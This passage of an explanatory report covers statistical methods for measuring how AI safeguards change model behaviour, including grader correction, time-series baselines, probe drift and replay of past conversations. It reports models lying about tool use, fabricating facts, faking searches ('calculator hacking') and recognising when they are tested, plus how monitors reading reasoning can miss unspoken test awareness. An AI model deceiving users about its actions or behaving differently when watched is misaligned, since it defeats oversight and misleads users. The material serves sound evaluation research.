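Newer graders may be less sensitive to style. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that adding text that changed only a reply's tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts from two AI graders and at most 0.6% from the others. But a small shift matters if the behaviour is rare or the safeguard's effect is small. Apologies are a particular concern because safety training may well produce more of them. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), an apologetic opening shifted the preferences of nine of eleven graders by more than 2%, usually in favour of the apologetic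 reply.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two models answered biology questions, and one was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. The grader's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The grader was barely better than chance on that model's answers, and in that case the correction divides by a number close to zero.

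This example is extreme because the models came from different developers, and a safeguard usually changes a model much less. But Fiedler also compared the two models on maths, where they were almost equally accurate and the grader's error rates did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still produced a significant difference between the models.

### Adding a few human labels

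Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones. A company could use it to estimate how often its model partially refuses requests.

1. The grader labels 100,000 replies from this week's traffic and flags 12% of them.
2. The company draws another 1,000 replies at random from the same traffic. People label these and find partial refusals in 8%.
3. The grader labels the same 1,000 replies and flags 11.5%.
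4. The grader flagged slightly less of the small sample than of the large one, so the small sample probably contains slightly too few partial refusals. The company therefore raises the human figure by some fraction, λ, of the half-point gap.

In general:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the small sample)

If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 8.25%. If λ is 0, the company ignores the grader. If λ is 1, the estimate is the grader's 12% minus the 3.5 points by which it overcounted in the small sample, or 8.5%.

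*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. Both samples come from the same traffic, so the grader's bias affects both of its rates equally on average and cancels out. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. If the grader in this example catches 80% of partial refusals and wrongly flags 6% of other replies, the best λ is about 0.5, and the estimate with 1,000 human labels is as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels alone.

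The gain is much smaller for rare behaviours. In the deception example, using the grader would help only about as much as adding 2% more human labels, and a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one that was deceptive.

The two methods fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the behaviour becomes more or less common after people label the calibration set, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference does not, because it needs human labels from the traffic it is measuring. A safeguard can change both how common a behaviour is and how often the grader misjudges it, so the safest approach is to have people label fresh random samples from before and after the change and to use prediction-powered inference on both. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* extends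 the method to weekly batches.

This doubles the cost of labelling, and it can't correct for a very poor grader. In Fiedler's biology example, prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Sometimes a grader isn't worth using at all. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, and the Rogan–Gladen correction didn't give a more precise estimate for any of them than using the same number of human labels directly.

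All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. A corrected rate therefore depends partly on who did the labelling when labellers disagree, as the clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies to people in distress often did.

### Keeping the grader fixed

Rewording a grader's instructions halfway through a comparison, perhaps because the grader is too strict, can change the measured rate of harmful replies even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each of them to grade the same set of replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Even prompts with the same structure, differing only in wording, moved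 a model's rate by up to 20 points. The effect varied a lot between models, and GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2 points.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. For a before-and-after comparison, though, keeping the same prompt matters more than finding the most accurate one. The company should fix the grader's model version, prompt and settings before the comparison starts, as OpenAI did with the graders in its replay study. A name like "deepseek-chat" is not enough to identify the version. The company should also keep the replies, where its privacy rules allow, so that it can regrade both periods if it has to change the grader.

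### Frozen probes on a changing model

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of text. The first stage of Anthropic's system, which uses little compute, is an example. If the company retrains the model, the activations change, and the same probe can start to give different results.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim studied 16 updates to public models, testing two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in all. In each case, they trained a probe on the old model to detect harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same probe, with the same threshold, on the new model.

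The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which turned a raw language model into a chat model. In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine cases were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of those nine and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

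The probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the Mistral case, the chance that a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. But the update had raised the scores of harmless prompts, pushing many over the threshold. A standard check that measures only this ranking flagged none of the 18 cases. It also missed the case where the false-positive rate fell and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

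Safety training may be especially disruptive to probes. Shire and Kim gave the original Mistral-7B 100 steps of further training on either safety data or general instructions, then tested probes at many layers. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was about 10 times its target after the safety training and 1.4 times after the general training. But in four later rounds of training, on models that had already had some further training, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. A company's update to a finished chat model is probably more like these later rounds.

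If a company retrains its model as a safeguard and leaves an old probe running, the probe's flag rate can jump even if users' requests haven't changed. To check for this, the company can store a set of harmless prompts and run them through the new model. Resetting the probe's threshold on such prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine of the first group of cases, without any new labels. However, it did not always restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

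## How is a baseline fitted to past traffic?

Once a company can measure a behaviour, it needs to estimate how common that behaviour would have been without the safeguard. The simplest estimate is last month's rate, but this can be wrong if the rate was already changing. Suppose a model refused 0.50% of requests in the four weeks before a launch and 0.57% in the week after, an increase of 0.07 percentage points. If refusals had already been rising by 0.002 percentage points a day, the rate would have reached about 0.535% that week without the safeguard, because the middle of that week comes 17.5 days after the middle of the earlier four. The existing trend would account for half of the increase.

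The error can be much larger. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined whether adapting web pages to AI search brought them more visitors from ChatGPT. In the study's last four weeks, the measure of these visits was 4.85 times its average before the change. But it had already been growing by about 11% a month, and after allowing for that growth, the study estimated a jump of only 1.82 times.

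### Separating the trend from the jump

Researchers in public health often handle this problem with an interrupted time series, a model that fits a line to the data before an event and allows the line to shift and tilt afterwards. For a safeguard, the model is

rate = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since launch)·after + season + error

"Time" counts days from the start of the data, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. The rate at the start is a, and b is the change in the rate per day before the launch. "Season" adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each day of the week, since people probably ask for more help with code on a Tuesday than on a Sunday. "Error" is the part of the rate that the other terms don't account for.

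The safeguard's estimated effect k days after launch is c + d·k, where c is the jump at launch, measured from the level the old trend predicted, and d is the change in the daily trend. If c is 0.05 points and d is −0.002 points per day, refusals jump by 0.05 points on launch day and return to the old trend after 25 days. Refusals could fall back like this if users learn to rephrase their requests.

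Real data show both jumps and changes in trend. When the Chinese platform Weibo began paying users to correct misinformation, the number of displayed corrections rose immediately and then declined, according to *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026). *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found no upward jump in em-dash use in US congressional press releases at the date it tested. Use had been roughly flat before that date but grew by about 45% a year afterwards, so an analyst who looked only for a jump would have missed the change.

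Some versions of the model define the last term differently, which changes the meaning of c. The equation above follows Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a widely used tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), instead multiplies "after" by the time since the start of the data. With a launch on day 90, a jump of 0.1 points and a slope change of 0.01 points a day, the coefficient on "after" would then be 0.1 − 90 × 0.01 = −0.8. Someone who read this as the jump would report that refusals fell by 0.8 points at launch, when they actually rose by 0.1 points.

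Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide before looking at the results whether they expect a jump, a change in slope or both. Otherwise, they may pick whichever version best fits random fluctuations. In the tutorial's example, Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places, the original researchers assumed an immediate jump because earlier evidence suggested that the short-term heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly. Analysts can similarly expect a jump from a blocking classifier, because it acts as soon as the company switches it on. Any effect that depends on users learning how the classifier behaves should appear more slowly, as a change in slope.

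### Forecasting the weeks after launch

The company can also fit the model, without c and d, only to traffic from before the launch and extend it forward. This forecast is the baseline, and the difference between it and the observed rate is the estimated effect. The company doesn't have to guess the shape of the effect, but it still needs to know how far the rate could differ from the forecast by chance.

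A prediction interval gives the range in which a future observation should fall if nothing has changed. The usual calculation assumes that each day's error is independent of the previous day's. But a news story or a school holiday can push the rate up for several days in a row. Because of this correlation between days, called autocorrelation, a week of data contains less information than seven independent days would.

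In the example at the start of this section, the forecast was 0.535% and the observed rate was 0.57%, a gap of 0.035 points. Suppose daily rates typically differ from the fitted line by 0.04 points. If the days were independent, a 95% interval for the week's average would be the forecast plus or minus 0.030, and the gap would look like a real change. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, the interval is plus or minus 0.046, and the gap is within the normal range. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the fitted line as exactly right. Accounting for uncertainty about the slope would widen them, and by more each week.

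Estimating the autocorrelation is also difficult. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested several methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points. All estimated the jump and the slope change correctly on average, but they underestimated the autocorrelation, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. The popular Newey–West correction, which the Weibo study used, did only slightly better than ignoring autocorrelation. For series of 12 points or more, Turner and colleagues preferred restricted maximum likelihood.

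The choice of method can determine whether a change counts as statistically significant. The same paper reanalysed a study of hospital infections before and after cleaners began using bleach. The methods gave similar estimates of the drop, but the p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. The paper also compared the methods on 190 published series, and pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair. A company should therefore choose its method and specify the shape of the effect it expects before the launch.

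The analyst can also test the baseline on dates when nothing happened. The analyst pretends the launch happened on an earlier day, fits the model, records the jump, and repeats this for many other days. If fake launches often produce jumps as large as the real one, the real jump is weak evidence that the launch had an effect. In the study of visitors from ChatGPT, the regression gave a p-value of 0.001 for the jump, but at least one fake date gave a larger jump, and the p-value based on all the fake dates was 0.16. The study calls its result suggestive, which seems right.

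### When the mix of requests changes

A trend line can't anticipate a sudden change in what people ask. Suppose coding makes up 80% of traffic and the model refuses 0.1% of coding requests. Health questions make up the other 20%, and the model refuses 1% of them. The overall refusal rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

If the mix becomes 60% coding and 40% health, the rate is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

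Refusals have gone up by nearly two-thirds although nothing about the model has changed.

To correct for this, the company weights the old refusal rate for each kind of request by that kind's new share of traffic, which raises the baseline from 0.28% to 0.46%. If the model also starts to refuse 1.1% of health questions after launch, the observed rate is 0.50%. Of the 0.22-point rise, 0.04 points are functional change and 0.18 points are mix shift.

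The company could instead apply the new refusal rates to the old mix. This gives 0.30%, a functional change of only 0.02 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect on current users, and the second measures what the effect would have been on last month's users. The old mix makes it easier to compare many weeks on one scale, but the company has to use the same mix throughout and state which one.

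The mix of users matters as well as the mix of requests. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied the programming forum Stack Overflow for a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. Among people who had mainly asked questions, the average number of answers per person jumped after the release. But those who answered in both periods averaged 2.77 answers before and 2.75 after. The group's average rose partly because many occasional answerers stopped, and partly because some new answerers were fairly active.

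A safeguard could produce a similar illusion by driving away the people it refuses most often. Reweighting by topic won't correct this if the people who left asked about the same topics as those who stayed. Following the same users over time would help, although their conversations can change too.

### A chatbot that drifted in four weeks

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reweighting to check whether a change in a chatbot's replies came from its users. The study analysed 386 conversations between 110 recruited participants and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it remembered earlier sessions.

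An AI grader sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within, or a request for help. It also sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, such as advice, follow-up questions, or a combined category for setting boundaries, pushing back and referring the user elsewhere. Chu and colleagues then estimated the chatbot's response policy for each week, which is the probability of each kind of reply given the user's state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the preferences that would best explain a series of choices. On conversations held back for testing, its predictions were about as good overall as those from smoothed counts of how often each kind of reply followed each state.

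The policy changed steadily. When users expressed distress from within, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and the probability of a boundary, pushback or referral rose by nearly 4. When the distress had an outside cause, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 6 points a week. A simpler analysis of the raw frequencies confirmed the fall for outside causes. It also showed a fall for distress from within, but that result was not statistically significant.

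Follow-up questions might have fallen because users had begun to talk about different things. The researchers checked this with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how much the weeks would differ by chance. The p-value was 0.578, so the differences between weeks in users' states were no larger than chance would often produce. A test on 110 people could miss a modest shift, so the reweighting is stronger evidence. With the mix of user states held at its week-one level, follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points over the study, compared with 6.2 points without the adjustment, so the change in users' states explained essentially none of the fall.

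The grader could also have been wrong, since it had caught only about a third of the boundary, pushback and referral replies that human labellers found. The researchers had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, relabel all the GPT-4.1 conversations without seeing the first labels. Claude Opus 4.8 also found that these replies became more common each week, rising from 2.9% to 6.0%.

These checks rule out a change in the five broad states, but users may still have disclosed more serious problems within each state. The chatbot's memory is another possible cause, because by the fourth week it was replying with three weeks of history. The study can't show which explanation is right, and it didn't examine organic traffic or a safeguard. But if a company had added a safeguard in the third week and followed the same people, it could easily have blamed the safeguard for a drift that was already under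 way. A fitted baseline should therefore allow for how long people have been using the product, especially after a surge of new users.

### Comparing all the replies at once

So far, the company has had to choose which behaviour to track, so it could miss a side effect that nobody thought of. Distribution tests compare whole collections of replies instead.

In a classifier two-sample test, the company takes equal numbers of replies from before and after the launch and trains a classifier on some of them to tell which period each came from. It then tests the classifier on the rest. If the two sets of replies have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guessing and will be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy reliably above 50% means the distributions differ.

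Maximum mean discrepancy needs no trained classifier. The company turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and chooses a formula for how similar two embeddings are. It then calculates

discrepancy² = average similarity within "before" + average similarity within "after" − 2 × average similarity between the two

If replies from the same period have an average similarity of 0.40 and replies from different periods have an average of 0.38, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.38) = 0.04. With a suitable similarity formula and unlimited data, the result is zero only when replies from the two periods have identical distributions. To judge whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the company can shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times and recalculate the result each time.

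Both tests start by assuming that the two collections come from exactly the same distribution, which is almost never true of real traffic. The distribution changes when a new phone comes out, exams begin, or the model starts using more bullet points. With 100,000 replies set aside for testing, a classifier that was right only 50.5% of the time would give a p-value below 0.001, which is strong evidence of a difference that might not matter.

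The same tests can miss rare but serious changes. Suppose a safeguard doubles the rate of deceptive replies from 0.1% to 0.2% and changes nothing else. Even the best possible classifier could then tell which period a reply came from only 50.05% of the time, and the company would need about 4 million test replies to distinguish that clearly from guessing. Counting deceptive replies directly would use the data much better.

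Embeddings can also respond to properties that nobody meant to measure. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, based on the similarity of their comments' embeddings. Liu retracted the finding that November in a reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), because the measure gave higher similarity to longer comments. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and their similarity scores did the same. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 changed their similarity by eight times the effect in the first paper.

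When Liu switched to a better embedding and compared only comments of similar length, the jump at ChatGPT's release fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is not statistically significant. The jump was also not unusual compared with those at fake release dates, ranking only at the 64th percentile among more than 2,000 possible dates. A safeguard that shortened a model's replies could distort an embedding-based comparison in the same way.

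Distribution tests are therefore better for deciding where to look than for deciding whether a safeguard did harm. The company can run the test on pairs of ordinary weeks from before the launch to see how large the differences usually are. It should also compare replies to the same kind of request, or the test will mostly detect changes in the mix of requests. If the difference across the launch is still unusually large, people can read the replies that the classifier most confidently labels as post-launch.

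### How much rates vary without a new model

Williams and colleagues used weekly production data for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the usual amount of data. They found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. The quarter of categories with the largest variation showed the reverse pattern. Some changes between models were large. For example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

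OpenAI's own updates to system prompts and other adjustments confound this comparison. The paper also lists reasons why traffic itself changes, including world events, new connections to outside tools, seasonal habits and privacy updates that alter which conversations are available.

Chance must account for some of the variation too. The study used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's fourteen weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5.6 per 100,000, so a week's sample would contain fewer than one on average. A weekly rate based on so few cases would swing between zero and several times its average even if the model, the users and the system prompt had stayed the same.

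Comparing the week before a launch with the week after is poor evidence of a safeguard's effect. For a typical category, ordinary variation was larger than the effect of replacing the whole model, and most safeguards probably have smaller side effects than that. A larger sample would reduce only the part of the variation that is due to chance. The margin of error should therefore reflect how much the rate has varied between past weeks, as well as the number of conversations in each week. If the company records every edit to the system prompt, it can also add those dates to the baseline model to explain more of the variation.

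### Which past traffic to use

A longer history makes it easier to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that it can make the baseline worse if the underlying trend has changed. They recommend plotting the data first. In Liu's reanalysis, the starting date made a large difference. The jump for conservative users in one forum was 0.13 standard deviations with data from 2019 onwards, but 0.61 and statistically significant with data from 2021 onwards. Progressive users in the same forum showed an even larger jump with the shorter history, so the result still didn't support the original claim about conservatives.

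Williams and colleagues sampled past conversations for replay from a long period to get broad coverage and protect against seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. AWS advises its customers to use a representative period that includes busy times, quiet times and seasonal variation.

For AI models, a full year of comparable data rarely exists. OpenAI's samples covered about fourteen weeks of GPT-5, four of GPT-5.1 and seven of GPT-5.2 before the next model arrived. That is enough to learn how weekdays differ from weekends, but not what happens every year during exams. One solution is to estimate the two parts of the baseline from different periods. Exams mainly change what people ask, so the company can forecast the share of each kind of request from several years of traffic and take the refusal rate for each kind from the current model's recent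 traffic. This works only if the categories have kept the same meaning and the season doesn't also change the requests within them.

### Earlier safeguards in the baseline

The baseline for a new safeguard should include the effects of safeguards that are already running, because they would have stayed on either way. But an earlier safeguard can distort the forecast if the company introduced it during the fitting period. Suppose a company extends a classifier to more users each day for two weeks, and refusals rise by 0.01 points a day. A line fitted to those two weeks predicts that refusals will keep rising at the same rate. If the rollout ends just as a second safeguard begins, refusals will level off, and the second safeguard will appear to have reduced them even if it had no effect.

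The company can leave out the rollout period or give each earlier change its own jump and slope in the model. The second option needs enough data between the changes. If two safeguards start a day apart, almost any split of the effect between them will fit equally well, and the company would need other evidence, such as a comparison group that received only one of them.

There may be little clean data left for fitting a baseline. For example, between Fable 5's return in July and the retraining of its biology classifier in August, the longest stretch without a change to its safeguards or subscription terms was about a month.

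### When to refit

A baseline becomes less reliable with age, because the uncertainty from the slope grows and conditions change. Refitting it every night keeps it current but gradually makes the safeguard's effect part of the baseline. Suppose refusals rise by 0.005 points a day and the company compares each day with the average of the previous 28. The average rises too, so the gap levels off at about 0.07 points within the first month. After 100 days, refusals will be 0.5 points higher, but the gap will be the same.

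To measure a safeguard's effect, the company should fit the baseline before the launch and keep its coefficients fixed until the evaluation ends. It can still update each request type's share of traffic, since these shares enter the calculation separately. It can also refit a second baseline regularly to spot sudden faults, but it should not use that baseline to judge slow changes.

After the evaluation, the company can accept the new behaviour as normal and fit a new baseline to traffic from after the launch. It also needs a new one whenever it replaces the model, changes the grader or redefines the categories. It should keep the old baselines and record why it replaced each one. Otherwise, it could accept small increases as normal, one at a time, without noticing that they add up to a large change.

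## Can replaying old conversations supply the baseline?

A fitted baseline needs a long stretch of stable history, which AI companies rarely have. Replay avoids this by keeping the requests the same and changing only the system that answers them. OpenAI tested replay on a large scale under the name Deployment Simulation. It measured how well replay predicts a new model's behaviour, so the results apply to safeguards only by analogy.

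### From old conversations to a forecast

The method that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. What remains is an opening, which may contain several earlier messages and replies.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each opening, under conditions as close to real use as possible.
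3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the company compares the results with the forecasts.

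The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 behaviours forecast for GPT-5.4 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after those models were already in use.

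The researchers registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These final forecasts were still blind to the outcomes, which no one on the team looked at until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the rates they were comparing replay against, and both had made replay look better. Correcting them raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with hard test prompts, and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with the previous model's rates. Because these corrections came late, the researchers do not treat the first result as confirmatory.

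### How good the forecasts were

In the best-known result, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes in which a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a launch. OpenAI's hard test prompts, which it collects from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, correctly predicted 7. The 13 changes come from three launches and cover only disallowed content, because the hard prompts don't test for anything else.

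Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Replay got all three changes right, but partly by luck, because it forecast the same 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies for every new model while the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10.

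For the 14 smaller changes, replay got 8 right and the hard prompts got 9. A company doesn't know before a launch which changes will be large, so the totals, 20 of 27 against 16 of 27, are a better guide to what it should expect.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

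The registered test compared these two forecasts using a score that measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. If a behaviour has a forecast rate of p and occurs in K of N replies, the score is

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Three behaviours had the largest effect on that average:

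| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as replay had predicted. But replay also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. This error cancelled out the gain from the accurate prediction. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

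Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. Grouping behaviours this way is not quite fair to either method, because the old rate is by definition a bad forecast for the first group and a good one for the second. News coverage has tended to leave out the overall result. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% success rate on large changes but doesn't mention the comparison with old rates.

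Replay had no advantage over the old rates when changes were small. A safeguard's side effects are probably small, so replay may not help to forecast them.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking in replayed conversations before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so there was nothing for replay to miss. One success with a fairly common behaviour is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

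### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay was unrealistic or because users started having different conversations. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, which they could do only after release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast rate / actual rate = (forecast rate / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / actual rate)

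The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, because only the openings differ while the model and replay software stay the same. The second compares replayed replies with replies from real use, keeping the model and the kind of conversation the same, to measure how unrealistic the replay is.

Suppose the forecast is 4 cases per 100,000, self-replay gives 5, and the actual rate is 20. The forecast is too low by a factor of 5, made up of a factor of 1.25 from changed conversations (5/4) and a factor of 4 from unrealistic replay (20/5). If one of these errors had made the forecast too high and the other too low, they would have partly cancelled, and the forecast could have looked accurate by chance.

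Unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve users, a problem they have since fixed.

A company can check the second factor before launching a safeguard, because the system without the safeguard is already in use. It can replay that system's recent conversations through it and see whether the replayed rates match those in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The replayed rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviours. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those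 for deception and similar behaviours were too large for chance to explain.

The fifth step, checking forecasts after release, has been harder to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its replay software too much to compare them fairly with what happened. To check whether its replays can be trusted, a company has to keep the old version of the software running until the outcomes are known.

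### Whether the model can tell

Replay would also mislead if the model behaved differently because it thought it was being tested. OpenAI notes that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was a test and having two monitors read the model's written reasoning.

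| Share of conversations | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

On all three measures, replay was much closer to real use than most traditional tests were. The separate copy seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as questions written in the style of an exam. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

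Oddly, the rates are lower in replay than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited in the meantime, can make a model suspect it is being tested. If replay produces fewer of these surprises, the model would have less reason for suspicion and fewer chances to misbehave when a tool fails.

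The last two measures depend on the model writing down what it suspects, so a model that noticed a test but didn't mention it would look unaware.

### Replacing live tools with simulated ones

In ordinary chat, the opening of the conversation contains most of what the model needs to reply. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, each depending on files, websites or services that have changed since the original conversation. A company can't run the replay on live systems either, because an untested model might cause the kind of harm the replay is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

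OpenAI's solution uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, each with a full record of the code at the time. They gave the simulator the original run of the task, a copy of the code where it could run commands, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to some network services.

To see whether the result was realistic, they showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

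A model may recognise a replay even when a judge can't tell it from the original run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap between replayed and original runs may be a difference between models, and OpenAI therefore considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. Still, Astra and Sol faced the same tasks with the same simulator, and Astra's reasoning showed this awareness over three times as often.

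The simulator is also most accurate when the new run follows the old one, because it can copy the original responses. If a safeguard makes an agent act differently, perhaps looking for a safer way to delete files, the simulator has to invent more of the responses. The replay with the safeguard would then be less realistic than the replay without it, and some of the difference between them could come from the simulator.

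### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehaviour rates in these replies differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replaying recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more often were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

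This is better than one might expect from conversations that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test on five models and found that WildChat also brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. But the estimates were imprecise overall, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours that depend more on tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to be working in the background, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little that would bring out these behaviours, since about two-thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages.

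Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to spot deception. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning often shows what the model really believed, the error roughly tripled.

An outsider could run the same WildChat openings before and after a company announces a safeguard. With errors this large, the absolute rates would mean little, but a big change between the two runs could still be worth investigating. Because the outsider could not switch the safeguard off, they could not separate its effect from the effects of anything else the company changed between the runs.

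### Replaying with the safeguard on and off

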